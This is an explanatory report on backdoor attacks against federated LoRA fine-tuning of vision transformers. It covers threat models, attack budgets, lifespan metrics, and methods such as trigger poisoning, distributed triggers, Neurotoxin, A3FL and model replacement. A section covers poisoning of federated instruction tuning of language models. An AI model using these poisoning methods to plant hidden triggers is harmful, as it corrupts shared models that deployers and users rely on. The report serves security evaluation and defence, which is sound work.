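# Backdoor attacks on federated LoRA fine-tuning of vision transformers

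## Federated fine-tuning of a vision transformer with LoRA, and what a backdoor is

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with many separate owners. Each participant, or client, trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the resulting model changes to a central server. The server combines these changes into a new shared model and sends it out again, which completes one round. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google proposed the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016) for mobile phones, whose photos and typed messages are often too private or too bulky to collect in a data centre. More recently, federated learning has become a way to adapt large pretrained models to new tasks. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) makes this practical because each client trains and uploads a small set of added parameters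 instead of the whole model.

Because the server receives parameters and never sees the images behind them, a dishonest client can train on doctored images and submit the result like any other client. This can plant a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes the shared model misclassify any image carrying a chosen mark. Most research on federated backdoors has dealt with convolutional networks trained from scratch. Vuillod, Moëllic and Dutertre (2025) describe *Watch Out for the Lifespan* as the first analysis of how LoRA changes such attacks, and most of the direct evidence on vision transformers still comes from their experiments.

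### How a vision transformer classifies an image

A transformer is a neural network that operates on a sequence of vectors. Researchers first developed it for text. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) applied it to images by cutting each image into squares and treating the squares like words. Vuillod and colleagues use the smallest of that paper's three models, ViT-Base, in their main experiments.

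The model divides an image of 224 × 224 pixels into 14 × 14 = 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels. Each pixel has three colour values, so a patch holds 768 numbers. A linear layer maps these to a vector that also has 768 entries (the match is a coincidence of this model size; ViT-Large uses vectors of 1,024). The model then puts one extra vector, the class token, at the front of the sequence and adds a learned position embedding to each of the 197 vectors to encode where each patch sits in the image. The class token contains no pixels and gathers information from the patches as the sequence passes through the network.

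The sequence passes through 12 blocks with the same structure, and each block has two parts. The first is self-attention, the only place in the network where information moves from one patch to another. The block multiplies every vector by three weight matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. For a given position it takes the dot product of that position's query with the keys of all positions, scales the results and converts them into weights that sum to one. The output at that position is the sum of all the values under these weights. With the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices Q, K and V, and d as the length of a single query:

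softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V

The query and key matrices therefore determine which positions information flows between, and the value matrix determines what information flows. ViT-Base runs 12 of these attention operations in parallel in every block, each on vectors of length 64, and a fourth matrix combines their outputs. Combined across all 12 operations, a block's query, key and value matrices are each 768 × 768.

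The second part of the block is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a two-layer network that expands each vector to 3,072 numbers, applies a non-linear function and compresses the result back to 768. It processes each position separately. The MLPs hold about two thirds of the model's roughly 86 million parameters, and the attention matrices hold nearly all the rest.

After the last block, the model uses only the class token. The classification head, a single linear layer, turns the token's 768 numbers into one score per class, and the model predicts the class with the highest score.

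Operators rarely train such a model from scratch. Vuillod and colleagues start from a public checkpoint, Hugging Face's *vit base patch16 224*. According to its model card, it was trained first on ImageNet-21k, a collection of some 14 million labelled images, and then on the ImageNet set with 1,000 classes. Their main new task is EuroSAT, which has 27,000 satellite images in ten classes of land use and land cover. The checkpoint's head has 1,000 outputs, so it does not fit a task with ten classes. When Dosovitskiy and colleagues move a model to a new task, they replace the old head with a linear layer whose weights all start at zero, which affects what the clients train.

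### One round of federated training

The standard procedure is Federated Averaging (FedAvg), which McMahan and colleagues introduced. With the settings Vuillod and colleagues use for EuroSAT, one round runs as follows.

1. The server selects 10 of the 100 clients at random.
2. It sends each of them the current global model.
3. Each selected client trains this model on its own images, going through them twice in batches of 16. The training set has 24,300 images, so an average client holds 243 and takes about 30 gradient steps.
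4. The client subtracts the parameters it received from those it ended up with and sends the difference, its update, to the server.
5. The server averages the ten updates and adds the average to the global model.

Write θₜ for the parameters of the global model in round t, θₖ for those of client k after local training, m for the number of selected clients and λ for the server's learning rate. Then the update of client k is Δₖ = θₖ − θₜ, and the server computes

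θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + (λ / m) · (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₘ)

With λ = 1, this is the average of the clients' models. The original version by McMahan and colleagues instead weights each client by its share of the data, nₖ/n, where nₖ is the number of examples on client k and n is the total. If ten clients are selected, a malicious one contributes a tenth of the average under the equal weights above, but under weighting by data size its influence depends on how much data it has, or claims to have if the server cannot check. A security assessment of a real system therefore depends on which version it runs.

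McMahan and colleagues tested whether averaging the parameters of separately trained networks produces a usable network. They used two small digit classifiers, each trained on its own 600 images. The average performed badly when the classifiers had started from different random parameters, but when they had started from the same parameters, it had a clearly lower loss on the full training set than either classifier alone. FedAvg relies on this effect, since all clients in a round start from the same global model. In federated fine-tuning, the first round starts from the pretrained weights.

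McMahan and colleagues consider it good for privacy that raw data never leaves the client, that the server has no reason to keep updates after applying them, and that averaging does not require the server to know who sent which update. Each of these also makes backdoors harder to detect. The server cannot inspect a client's images or labels, and if it discards the updates, it cannot examine them later.

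### LoRA and PiSSA

If clients fine-tune all the weights, each uploads about 86 million numbers per round. At four bytes per number, that is about 344 megabytes, which takes nearly six minutes to upload at one megabyte per second, the speed McMahan and colleagues treat as a typical upper limit. Each client also needs enough memory to train the entire model.

Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper method, which they tested on language models. Their hypothesis was that the change a weight matrix undergoes during fine-tuning has a simple structure, so that a matrix of low rank can represent it. For a pretrained matrix W₀ with m rows and n columns, they keep W₀ frozen and train only a correction, the product of two thin matrices:

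W = W₀ + AB

A has m rows and r columns, B has r rows and n columns, and the rank r is far smaller than m or n. In the original paper, Hu and colleagues write the product as BA because they put the input on the right, while Vuillod and colleagues write AB. This report uses AB with the input on the left, so A multiplies the input first. A also multiplies the input first in the original paper, although the matrix shapes there are transposed.

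The rank r acts as a bottleneck. A shrinks a vector of 768 numbers to r numbers, and B expands these back to 768. With r = 2, the correction to any query or value is therefore a mixture of only two fixed directions. Hu and colleagues also multiply the product BA by a constant, α/r, to reduce the need for retuning when the rank changes. The formulas here omit this constant.

In the standard initialisation, A starts with random values and B with zeros. The product is then zero, and the adapted model initially behaves exactly like the pretrained one. There is a cost to this. The gradient for A contains B as a factor, so A receives no gradient at all until B has moved away from zero. Meng, Wang and Zhang (2024), in *PiSSA*, argue that training with LoRA wastes many steps near its starting point for this reason, and they propose a different start. Singular value decomposition writes any matrix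 as a sum of simple pieces, ordered by size:

W₀ = USVᵀ

PiSSA puts the r largest pieces into the trainable matrices and leaves the remainder in a frozen matrix W_res:

A = Uᵣ√Sᵣ, B = √SᵣVᵣᵀ, W₀ = W_res + AB

Here Uᵣ and Vᵣ are the first r columns of U and V, and Sᵣ holds the r largest singular values. The model's output is again unchanged at the start, but training now acts on the strongest components of the original weights. Since AB no longer starts at zero, the difference between the trained matrix and W₀ can have a rank of up to 2r. With r = 2, PiSSA therefore allows a change of rank up to 4, compared with 2 under standard LoRA.

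The evidence for PiSSA's advantage comes from centralised training of language models. On GSM8K, a benchmark of mathematical word problems, Meng and colleagues report 53.07% accuracy for LLaMA 2-7B with PiSSA and 42.30% with ordinary LoRA, with the same number of trained parameters. Vuillod and colleagues use PiSSA in all their main experiments. They also ran the experiments with the standard initialisation and saw no difference that would change their conclusions.

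LoRA can work with a very small rank on some tasks. When Hu and colleagues adapted the query and value matrices of GPT-3, accuracy on WikiSQL, a task of translating questions into database queries, was 73.4% with r = 1 and 73.5% with r = 64. They do not expect such small ranks to suffice for every task, and give the example of a language the model has never seen. Small ranks do seem to suffice for EuroSAT, where Vuillod and colleagues report about 97% accuracy at ranks 2, 8 and 32 and with full fine-tuning. When accuracy depends this little on rank, an operator can choose the rank with backdoors in mind.

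In the federated version, each client sends the server its A and B for every adapted matrix. The server commonly averages the A matrices and the B matrices separately. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Communication-Efficient and Accurate Approach for Aggregation in Federated Low-Rank Adaptation* that this does not give the same result as averaging the products AB.

### What the clients actually train

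LoRA can adapt any subset of a transformer's weight matrices, but the usual choice is the query and value matrices of every attention block. Hu and colleagues found that this pair gave the best overall results on GPT-3 for a fixed number of parameters, and Vuillod and colleagues adapt the same matrices in the vision transformer.

In ViT-Base, each adapted matrix is 768 by 768, so A and B have 768r entries each, or 1,536r together. The model has 12 blocks with two adapted matrices each, which gives 24 matrices and 36,864r LoRA parameters in total, or 73,728 at r = 2.

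Vuillod and colleagues, however, report 81.4 thousand trained parameters at that rank. The new classification head accounts for the difference. It has 768 × 10 weights and 10 biases, or 7,690 parameters, which added to the adapters' 73,728 makes 81,418. This match implies that their clients train the full head along with the adapters. They need to, because a head that starts at zero and never changes would give every class the same score for every image.

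The same arithmetic reproduces a published parameter count. *Image classification using LoRA*, a tutorial for Hugging Face's adapter library, adapts the query and value matrices of ViT-Base at r = 16 for a task with 101 classes. The formula gives 36,864 × 16 = 589,824 parameters for the adapters and 77,669 for the head, and the total of 667,493 matches the tutorial's count exactly. The library's current documentation repeats the example and lists the classifier among the modules to train and save in addition to the LoRA layers. Idiap Research Institute's *mednet.config.classify.models.vit_small_lora*, a configuration for a smaller vision transformer, also combines LoRA on the attention layers with a trainable head. These examples suggest that training the head in full is ordinary practice.

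| Setting | LoRA parameters | Head | Total trained | Share of 85.9 million | Upload at 4 bytes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 2 | 73,728 | 7,690 | 81,418 | 0.09% | 0.33 MB |
| r = 8 | 294,912 | 7,690 | 302,602 | 0.35% | 1.2 MB |
| r = 32 | 1,179,648 | 7,690 | 1,187,338 | 1.4% | 4.7 MB |
| Full fine-tuning | none | included | about 85.9 million | 100% | about 344 MB |

The figure of 85.9 million parameters for the whole model comes from Vuillod and colleagues. A ten-class version should have 85,806,346, based on Hugging Face's count, but the difference is too small to affect any of the comparisons.

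Clients thus train the head as well as the adapters, although they are commonly said to train "only the adapters". The head has the same size at every rank, so a server that examined only the A and B matrices would miss 9.4% of a client's update at r = 2 and 0.6% at r = 32. It would also miss the layer that computes the final class scores, including the score for the attacker's target class.

All other weights stay at their pretrained values, so everything the model learns from the clients, including any backdoor, is stored in the adapters and the head. An operator could remove the backdoor by resetting both to their starting values, but this would also erase everything else learned in federated training.

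### What a backdoor is

Before training, a malicious client paints a red square of 5 by 5 pixels into the top left corner of a satellite image of a forest and changes the label from "forest" to class 2. The red square is the trigger and class 2 is the target class, as in the baseline attack that Vuillod and colleagues run. The client does this to some of its images, leaves the rest unchanged, and trains as usual. To fit both groups, the local model has to classify ordinary images correctly and associate the red square with class 2. If enough of this association survives the averaging on the server, the global model will assign a forest, a river or a motorway to class 2 whenever the square is present.

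The trigger can be a very small part of the input. If the client paints the square at the model's full input resolution, it covers 25 of 50,176 pixels and lies entirely within the first of the 196 patches. The class token contains no pixels, so the square can affect the prediction only if attention carries information about it from that patch to the class token. LoRA adapts the query and value matrices, which both take part in this transfer. This is an inference from the architecture, not a measured result, but it makes it less surprising that a backdoor can fit into so few parameters.

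The literature calls an attack that simply tries to ruin the global model a Byzantine attack. It lowers the model's accuracy, which the operator will notice. A backdoor attacker instead wants the model to work well on all ordinary images, because only then will anyone deploy it. Evaluating a backdoor therefore requires two numbers. Clean accuracy is the share of test images without a trigger that the model classifies correctly. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test images that the model assigns to the target class. Suppose the evaluator adds the red square to all 2,400 test images from the nine other classes, and the model assigns 2,160 of them to class 2. The ASR is then 90%.

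The example leaves out images that belong to class 2 because a clean model would assign most of them to class 2 anyway. With ten classes of similar size, including them would produce an ASR of around 10% even without a backdoor.

In the EuroSAT experiments, Vuillod and colleagues found that clean accuracy stayed at about 97% with and without an attack at every rank they tried. An operator who monitors only accuracy would see nothing unusual. The operator of a real system can't measure the ASR either, because that requires the trigger, which researchers have in their own experiments but only the attacker knows in a real attack.

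### Why a backdoor may fade

In centralised training, poisoned images that enter the dataset normally stay there, so the model keeps training on them until the end. In federated learning, the poisoned updates can stop earlier. The attacker may lose control of the compromised devices, the server may exclude them, or random selection may skip them for a while. The other clients continue to train, and each round adds their updates to the parameters that hold the backdoor.

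Two effects then work against the attacker, though neither is certain to remove the backdoor. Within a round, averaging dilutes a malicious update, since it may be combined with nine honest ones. Over later rounds, honest training can gradually overwrite what the malicious clients put in. But honest clients have no images with the red square, so their training does not directly correct the false association. It weakens the association only to the extent that learning from ordinary images happens to change the parameters the backdoor depends on. When the model already classifies those images well, the gradients tend to be small, and the parameters may hardly change.

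For this reason, the ASR when the attack stops is a poor guide to the risk hundreds of rounds later, when the operator may deploy the model. Vuillod and colleagues therefore measure persistence separately as a lifespan, which is the last round in which the ASR still exceeds a fixed level, such as 60%. A backdoor with a near-perfect ASR but a short lifespan may be gone before anyone deploys the model, while one that took hold more slowly could still be there.

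## Specifying the attacker: time, number of clients and method

How long a backdoor lasts depends on when the attack stopped and how much the attacker had contributed by then, and published evaluations differ widely on both. According to Vuillod and colleagues, most studies underestimate or barely describe two factors: whether the system is meant to train for a long time, and whether the attacker has only a limited time to act. A threat model must also state how many clients the attacker controls, how much of their data carries the trigger, and whether the attacker can alter the training and the updates as well as the data.

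### How long the training lasts

Vuillod and colleagues advise operators who train to a target accuracy to stop as soon as the model reaches it, because a backdoor often takes more rounds to learn than the ordinary task. In their EuroSAT runs with the red square, clean accuracy had passed 95% by round 12 even at the lowest rank, but the ASR did not start to rise before round 15. Stopping at round 12 would therefore have left the backdoor almost ineffective.

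This order may not hold elsewhere. *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* (Zhao, Hu and Liu, 2026), a study of language models, starts from earlier findings that models often learn a backdoor faster than the main task. Before relying on early stopping, an operator should plant a test backdoor in a simulation of the system and compare how quickly the model learns the backdoor and the main task.

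Other systems, such as keyboard prediction on phones and predictive maintenance in industry, keep training indefinitely because their data changes. A backdoor that survives for hundreds of rounds can then end up in several releases of the model. Vuillod and colleagues represent this continuous training with 1,500 rounds.

### How long the attacker can act

Most recent experiments let malicious clients take part only during a fixed span of rounds, the attack window. Vuillod and colleagues use windows of 30 and 200 rounds, both starting at round 0. During the window, the server may select malicious clients like any others. The experimenters then remove them and continue training with honest clients only, so they can measure the backdoor's injection and lifespan separately.

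There are practical reasons to expect such a limit. *A3FL* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2023) argues that nobody can realistically keep attacking a production system through all its periodic updates. *Neurotoxin* (Zhang, Panda and colleagues, 2022) notes that an attacker may control only a limited set of devices, or that the operator may retrain the model on trusted devices as a defence.

The server may also exclude suspicious clients, but only if it can see their individual updates. Under secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol, it sees only the combined update and has little basis for excluding anyone. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) points out that such protocols make attacks particularly hard to detect and correct. A short attack window is also a poor assumption for a small federation of organisations. If ten hospitals train a model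 together and an intruder controls the computers of one, that hospital takes part in every round until somebody notices. An evaluator of such a system should let the attack run for as long as an intrusion could plausibly go unnoticed.

The timing of the attack window matters as well as its length. Zhang, Jia and colleagues start their attack at round 1,900 of 2,000. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *DBA*, wait until clean accuracy has converged, which takes 200 rounds on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Honest clients make large changes to the model at round 0 but hardly change it late in training, so results from early and late windows are not interchangeable, even at equal length. Real attacks may also come in several waves. Vuillod and colleagues suggest testing repeated windows, or an attacker who gradually goes from one client to five and then loses them again,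 but they leave both to future work.

### From malicious clients to malicious updates

Only clients that the server selects can influence a round. With 5 malicious clients among 100 and 10 selected per round, as in the experiments of Vuillod and colleagues, the average number of malicious updates per round is 10 × 5/100 = 0.5. For a window of T rounds in a system with N clients, of which M are malicious, and n selections per round, the expected total is

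U = T · n · M / N

A window of 30 rounds thus delivers about 15 malicious updates and one of 200 rounds about 100. They arrive irregularly. The probability that a round contains no malicious client at all is

C(95, 10) / C(100, 10) ≈ 0.58

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. About 34% of rounds contain exactly one malicious client and 8% contain two or more. In a 30-round window, 17 or 18 rounds typically pass without any attack.

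The total also varies between runs, with a standard deviation of about 3.6 updates for the short window and 9.3 for the long one. Two short runs with identical settings can easily deliver 11 and 19 updates, so a comparison of two attacks based on one short run each partly reflects chance. Experimenters can avoid this by using the same sequence of selected clients for every attack and by reporting how many malicious updates arrived.

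The same five clients would be a far weaker threat in a large population. One task in *Neurotoxin* selects 10 of 8,000 devices per round. Five malicious devices would deliver one update every 160 rounds on average, or about one in a 200-round window. To average 0.5 malicious updates per round, the attacker would need 400 devices. *Neurotoxin* assumes that an attacker can compromise less than 1% of devices, while the ViT experiments assume 5%. Assuming 5% implies a strong attacker in a phone network but a modest one in a federation of 20 companies, where it means one malicious member.

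Some experiments put attackers into every round instead of selecting clients at random. Wen, Geiping and colleagues (2022), in *Thinking Two Moves Ahead*, consider long unbroken runs of attacks unrealistic when the server draws clients at random from a large pool. In the ViT settings, for example, the probability that all 30 rounds of the short window contain at least one malicious client is about 4 in a trillion. But attacks can succeed even when malicious clients are rarely selected. In one experiment by Wen and colleagues, only 100 of 20,000 contributions were malicious, and these came at random times in the first 500 rounds. A standard attack still had 20% backdoor accuracy at the end of training. Their own attack, which simulates the coming updates of honest clients and optimises against them, had 60%.

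*SoK* (Lian, Zeng and Wang, 2026), a review with its own experiments, defines the attacker's budget by five quantities: the number of malicious clients, the updates they submit to aggregation, the poisoned samples used to produce those updates, the total weight the updates receive, and the number of trigger pixels in the samples. In the short ViT window, 5 malicious clients submit about 15 updates. Each update has a weight of one tenth in its round, for a total of 1.5. An average client holds 243 images and poisons a quarter of them, so the updates use about 910 poisoned samples, if each image counts once per update. Each trigger is a square of 25 pixels, so the samples contain about 23,000 trigger pixels.

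Few papers report enough information for this calculation. Lian and colleagues examined 15 papers that use the distributed backdoor attack of Xie and colleagues as a comparison. Four do not state how many clients run the attack, and eight do not state whether the server selects these clients at random or the experimenters force them into the rounds. The table shows how much budgets differ among papers that give enough information. The values in the last column come from the formula above or directly from the set-up.

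| Experiment | Malicious clients | How they enter a round | Attack window | Expected malicious updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vuillod and colleagues, short | 5 of 100 | Random, 10 selected | 30 rounds | 15 |
| Vuillod and colleagues, long | 5 of 100 | Random, 10 selected | 200 rounds | 100 |
| Zhang, Jia and colleagues | 1 to 20 of 100 | Random, 10 selected | 100 rounds | 10 to 200 |
| Zhang, Panda and colleagues | One device per attacked round | At a fixed frequency | 40 or more attacked rounds | 40 or more |
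| Wen and colleagues, random case | One user at a time | At random moments | 500 rounds | 100 |
| Lian and colleagues, random case | 4 of 100 | Random, 10 selected | 200 rounds | 80 |
| Lian and colleagues, forced case | 4 of 100 | In every round | 20 rounds | 80 |
| Xie and colleagues, repeated attack | 4 | In every round, with 6 honest clients | Varies | 4 per round |

The number of delivered updates also helps explain why the attack takes fewer rounds with more malicious clients. Vuillod and colleagues repeated the red-square attack with 2, 5 and 10 malicious clients, which gives an expected 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0 malicious updates per round. Under full fine-tuning, the ASR reached 95% after 99, 29 and 18 rounds respectively, or about 20, 15 and 18 malicious updates. For LoRA at r = 2, it took 186, 53 and 31 rounds, or roughly 37, 27 and 31 updates. Going from 2 to 10 malicious clients cuts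 the number of rounds by a factor of five or six, while the number of updates stays in a narrow range. Chance in the selection of clients could account for much of the remaining difference.

An operator can use this to roughly translate the published results to another selection rate. The translation becomes unreliable if malicious updates arrive much less often than in these tests, because honest clients then have more rounds to undo each one. The same finding also suggests that the short, 15-update window ends before the backdoor is complete at r = 2, which distorts any later measurement of its lifespan.

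### Poisoned share and control over the client

A malicious client can poison only some of its images. Vuillod and colleagues set the share at 25%, as do Zhang, Jia and colleagues. Xie and colleagues poison 5 images per batch of 64 on CIFAR-10 and 20 per batch of 64 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They expect a larger share to strengthen the backdoor at first, but too large a share to reduce clean accuracy.

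In the ViT experiments, the share of poisoned data made little difference. With five malicious clients and full fine-tuning, the ASR reached 95% after 29 rounds at a share of 25%, 32 rounds at 50% and 29 rounds at 100%. Doubling the number of malicious clients instead cut the time to 18 rounds. Vuillod and colleagues attribute this to norm clipping, a defence in which the server shrinks any update whose overall size exceeds a limit. Poisoning more of a client's data cannot push its update past that limit, so adding clients, each of which sends its own update, has more effect. The one exception in their data was at r = 2, where raising the share from 25% to 100% shortened the time from 53 to 33 rounds. For the smallest adapters, an evaluation at 25% alone may therefore underestimate the attacker.

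Attackers differ in how much of the client they control. One who can only alter data might be an employee who adds marked images to a company's archive while the official client software runs unchanged. An attacker who also controls the training can change its settings. On CIFAR-10, Xie and colleagues' attackers train for six passes over their data instead of two, at half the learning rate. The strongest attacker edits the update before sending it. Xie and colleagues consider control of local training quite practical, since each dataset usually belongs to the party that trains on it. Zhang, Panda and colleagues give the example of a company that installs manipulated firmware on its employees' phones.

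An attacker who can manipulate model updates can need far fewer clients than one who can only poison data. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018), reaching 50% backdoor accuracy on a word-prediction task with 80,000 participants took 8 malicious participants when they could manipulate updates and 400 when they could only poison data. The update manipulation method, model replacement, scales up the malicious update until it outweighs the honest ones. Norm clipping largely removes this advantage, and Wen and colleagues describe clipping as widely adopted in industrial systems. A threat model that gives the attacker control over updates should therefore also state whether the server limits their size.

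Even the strong attackers in these papers cannot change how the server combines updates or interfere with other clients. Zhang, Jia and colleagues also assume that the attacker does not know which defence the server uses.

### Four attacks and what they require

Vuillod and colleagues test four attacks on the vision transformer, each with five malicious clients and norm clipping.

The baseline attack uses the fixed red square from the previous section. It requires no access to the client software, no extra computing time, and no coordination beyond agreeing on the square and the target class, so almost any malicious participant can carry it out. However, the trigger does not adapt to the model, and the poisoned updates may change the same weights that honest clients are about to change.

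The distributed backdoor attack (DBA) of Xie and colleagues splits the trigger into pieces. Each malicious client trains on images containing one piece, and the attacker later shows the model the complete trigger, which no client used in training. This is meant to make each update less conspicuous. Vuillod and colleagues split the square trigger into four patches, and each malicious client picks one at random whenever it takes part. In a 30-round window, each patch appears in only about four updates. Each poisoned image also contains only a quarter of the trigger's pixels, so the model needs more rounds to learn the backdoor properly. This version of the attack requires only poisoned data. The original assumed much more, including control of local training and attackers in every round, and compared four attackers with one, so DBA's reputation partly reflects the attacker's greater resources.

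Lian and colleagues tested how small networks and convolutional networks respond to single pieces of a trigger on image tasks. In models trained on pieces, the best single piece reached a median of 86% of the ASR of the full trigger, against 19% in models trained on the complete trigger. None of the models needed all the pieces. Split training thus seems to create several triggers that each work in part, and an evaluator who tests only the complete trigger can miss a smaller one that also works. The percentages may differ for a vision transformer with LoRA, but testing the pieces separately takes very little effort.

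Neurotoxin, from the paper of that name, tries to make the backdoor last by limiting which weights the attacker changes. It is based on the premise that a small number of weights account for most of the change that honest clients make in a round. The attacker uses the latest change in the global model to predict which weights these will be, and excludes them from the malicious update so that honest training is less likely to overwrite the backdoor. Vuillod and colleagues exclude the top 5% of weights, which at r = 2 means about 4,070 of the 81,418 trained parameters.

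The method adds negligible computation, and Zhang, Panda and colleagues describe it as one added line of code. Unlike the baseline and DBA as Vuillod and colleagues implement them, it requires control over training or updates. It also requires a recent change of the global model. If the server sends the model only to selected clients, the attacker sees two consecutive versions only when it has a client in two consecutive rounds. With 5 malicious clients among 100, the round before a given attack includes at least one of them in 42% of cases. Otherwise the attacker has to use an older change, which may be a worse forecast.

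In the original experiments, Neurotoxin's benefit was large for a small recurrent network that predicts the next word in Reddit comments. Backdoor accuracy fell below 50% after 11 rounds with the standard attack and after 67 with Neurotoxin. On the fully fine-tuned vision transformer with a 30-round window, Vuillod and colleagues saw only a slight advantage over the baseline after round 100. They note that this agrees with the original results on GPT-2, the larger of the language models tested there.

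A3FL, by Zhang, Jia and colleagues, changes the trigger instead of leaving it fixed. A malicious client first makes a copy of the global model and trains it to classify triggered images correctly, as if the server had discovered the trigger and were trying to remove it. It then adjusts the pixels of the trigger so that both the current model and this repaired copy choose the target class. If θ is the current model, θ′ the repaired copy, δ the trigger, y* the target class and L the classification error, the trigger minimises the average over the client's images x of

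L(x with δ, y*; θ) + c · L(x with δ, y*; θ′)

where c sets the weight of the second part. The repaired copy stands in for future honest training and for defences, neither of which the attacker can observe. Afterwards, the client poisons its data with the new trigger and trains. If the server selects several malicious clients in the same round, they all use a trigger that one of them has optimised, so they need a way to communicate while the round is running.

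This makes a small number of malicious updates more effective. On CIFAR-10 with a convolutional network, norm clipping and a single malicious client, Zhang, Jia and colleagues report an ASR of 99.75% for A3FL and at most 13.9% for the four attacks they compared it with. By the formula above, that client would have sent only about ten updates. The comparison did not include a plain fixed patch. On the vision transformer with a 30-round window, A3FL's backdoor was also learned fastest and lasted longest, but the attack took more than 20 times as long to run as the others. A server with a tight deadline for updates could exclude such a slow client, unless the attacker has much faster hardware than the honest participants.

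A3FL's ASR is also harder to interpret, because an optimised trigger is partly designed to fool the model as it already is. Some of the trigger's success may therefore not depend on anything the malicious clients have planted. An evaluator can check this by applying the final trigger to a model trained without malicious clients. Only the amount by which the attacked model's ASR exceeds this model's ASR is evidence of a planted backdoor.

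More recent attacks focus on persistence. *SPA* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) brings the model's internal representation of triggered images close to that of ordinary images from the target class, rather than training the model to link a trigger directly to a label. The backdoor therefore becomes part of how the model recognises that class. The paper assumes one malicious client with a limited number of rounds and reports that the backdoor still works after 1,000 rounds without that client, while conventional backdoors typically decay after 100 to 200. *Coupled Trigger Optimization and Vulnerable Parameter Alignment for Persistent Backdoor Attacks* (ICML 2026) combines an optimised trigger with a choice of parameters that remain stable under repeated averaging and also matter for the model's normal work. It also reports longer persistence than earlier attacks.

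Both claims rest on the inventors' own comparisons. They do not carry over directly to LoRA, where a low rank can by itself make a backdoor triggered by a plain red square last longer. For a threat model, the claims mainly imply that a small number of malicious clients or a short attack window is not enough reason to dismiss the risk.

### Poisoned data without malicious clients

The attacks described so far all involve a malicious participant. Zhao and colleagues examine a case where every client and the server follow the rules, but some of the training data comes from a contaminated source. An attacker might publish poisoned samples on a public platform or submit them to a crowdsourcing project, and honest clients then unknowingly train on them. A group of mapping companies could face this problem if they all used a public archive of satellite images that somebody had tampered with.

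The evidence comes from language models. Zhao and colleagues used LoRA with r = 4 to fine-tune Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B on two question-answering datasets, with 10 clients and 100 rounds. Their trigger was either the ordinary word "Firstly" or a rare string such as "cf". When poisoned samples made up 10% of the training data and were scattered across it, the attack success rate (ASR) was between 92.8% and 99.5% in all eight combinations of model, dataset and trigger. When they spread the samples evenly over the clients, poisoning 2% of the data produced an ASR above 70%, and the ASR levelled off near 95% once the share reached 6%. Accuracy on ordinary questions fell only slightly as the share rose.

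At a constant poison ratio of 10%, the ASR also rose with the number of affected clients, from below 1% with one out of ten to above 60% with four. Zhao and colleagues explain this as a signal that adds up, because the poisoned samples push all affected clients in a similar direction and averaging preserves that part of their updates. They measure the signal's strength as the ratio of the part of the global update that points in the backdoor direction to the rest of the update. They estimate that direction by comparing affected clients with clean ones, which is possible in an experiment. An operator does not know which clients are affected and so can't use the ratio to detect an attack.

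The experiments support a narrower claim than the abstract, which calls existing defences "fundamentally ineffective" against scattered poisoning. Krum, which looks for updates that lie close to the others, and FreqFed, which screens updates by their frequency content, kept the ASR near zero as long as fewer than half of the clients held poisoned data. FoundationFL did not stop the ASR from rising even then. All three defences failed once most clients held poisoned data. This is plausible for methods that treat the majority as normal, and a poisoned public dataset could easily reach most clients if it were popular.

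Here the poisoned samples stay on the clients' disks and influence the model whenever those clients train, so the attack has no window that closes when malicious clients lose access or the server excludes them. There are no benign-only rounds in which to measure the backdoor's lifespan, and excluding the affected participants would mean excluding honest ones. The delivered budget can also be much larger. If all ten clients hold poisoned data and take part in each of 100 rounds, 1,000 updates carry some of the backdoor, compared with about 15 in the short ViT window. Yet the share of poisoned data need not be much larger. The five malicious clients in the ViT experiments poison about 1.25% of all training images, compared with the 2% that took the language models past an ASR of 70%.

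An evaluator should specify scattered poisoning by the share of poisoned samples, the share of clients that hold them, and the time until somebody finds and removes the samples. How long the backdoor persists becomes relevant only after that removal.

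## Measuring how fast a backdoor is learned and how long it lasts at each LoRA rank

In the experiments of Vuillod and colleagues, models with a low LoRA rank learned the backdoor more slowly and also forgot it more slowly once the malicious clients had gone. Which effect dominates depends on how long the attack runs. After a 30-round attack, the backdoor disappeared sooner at lower ranks, but after a 200-round attack, it lasted longest at the lowest rank.

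### Convergence time and lifespan

Vuillod and colleagues test the global model throughout the training. Let ACC(θₜ) be its clean accuracy in round t and ASR(θₜ) its attack success rate. The convergence time is the first round in which one of these exceeds a chosen level x:

tcACC(x) = min { t : ACC(θₜ) > x }

tcASR(x) = min { t : ASR(θₜ) > x }

The lifespan is the last round in which the ASR exceeds a chosen level:

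l(x) = max { t : ASR(θₜ) > x }

They use 95% for the convergence times and 60% for the lifespan.

Suppose an attack runs from round 0 to round 200, the ASR first exceeds 95% in round 32, and it last exceeds 60% in round 960. The convergence time is then 32 and the lifespan l(x) is 960. Malicious clients were still refreshing the backdoor during the first 200 rounds, so it survived only 760 benign-only rounds, meaning rounds without any malicious client. This number equals l(x) − T, where T is the last round of the attack window, and an operator needs it to decide how long to keep training after an intrusion.

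Other papers build this subtraction into their definition of lifespan. Zhang, Panda and colleagues number the rounds from the first one without the attacker, and Zhang, Jia and colleagues start the lifespan at the end of the attack window. The definition in *Chameleon* (2023), another attack on image classifiers, also uses the round in which the attacker stops poisoning. *Infighting in the Dark* (2024), which studies several attackers with different target classes, reports a lifespan of "over 900 rounds" after extending training from 2,100 to 3,000 rounds, which fits a count that starts at round 2,100. The formula of Vuillod and colleagues has no such starting point, so a lifespan of 330 in their paper can mean 130 benign-only rounds, while in the other papers it would mean 330.

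The measured lifespan also depends on the ASR threshold. Both Zhang papers use 50%, which gives a longer lifespan than 60% on the same declining curve. A model is not necessarily safe once its ASR falls below either threshold. At an ASR of 59%, for example, the lifespan has ended under the 60% threshold, but the model still assigns more than half of all marked images to the attacker's class. An operator who wants to release the model needs to know how long the ASR takes to fall to a much lower level, such as 15%, and the published tables do not include this figure.

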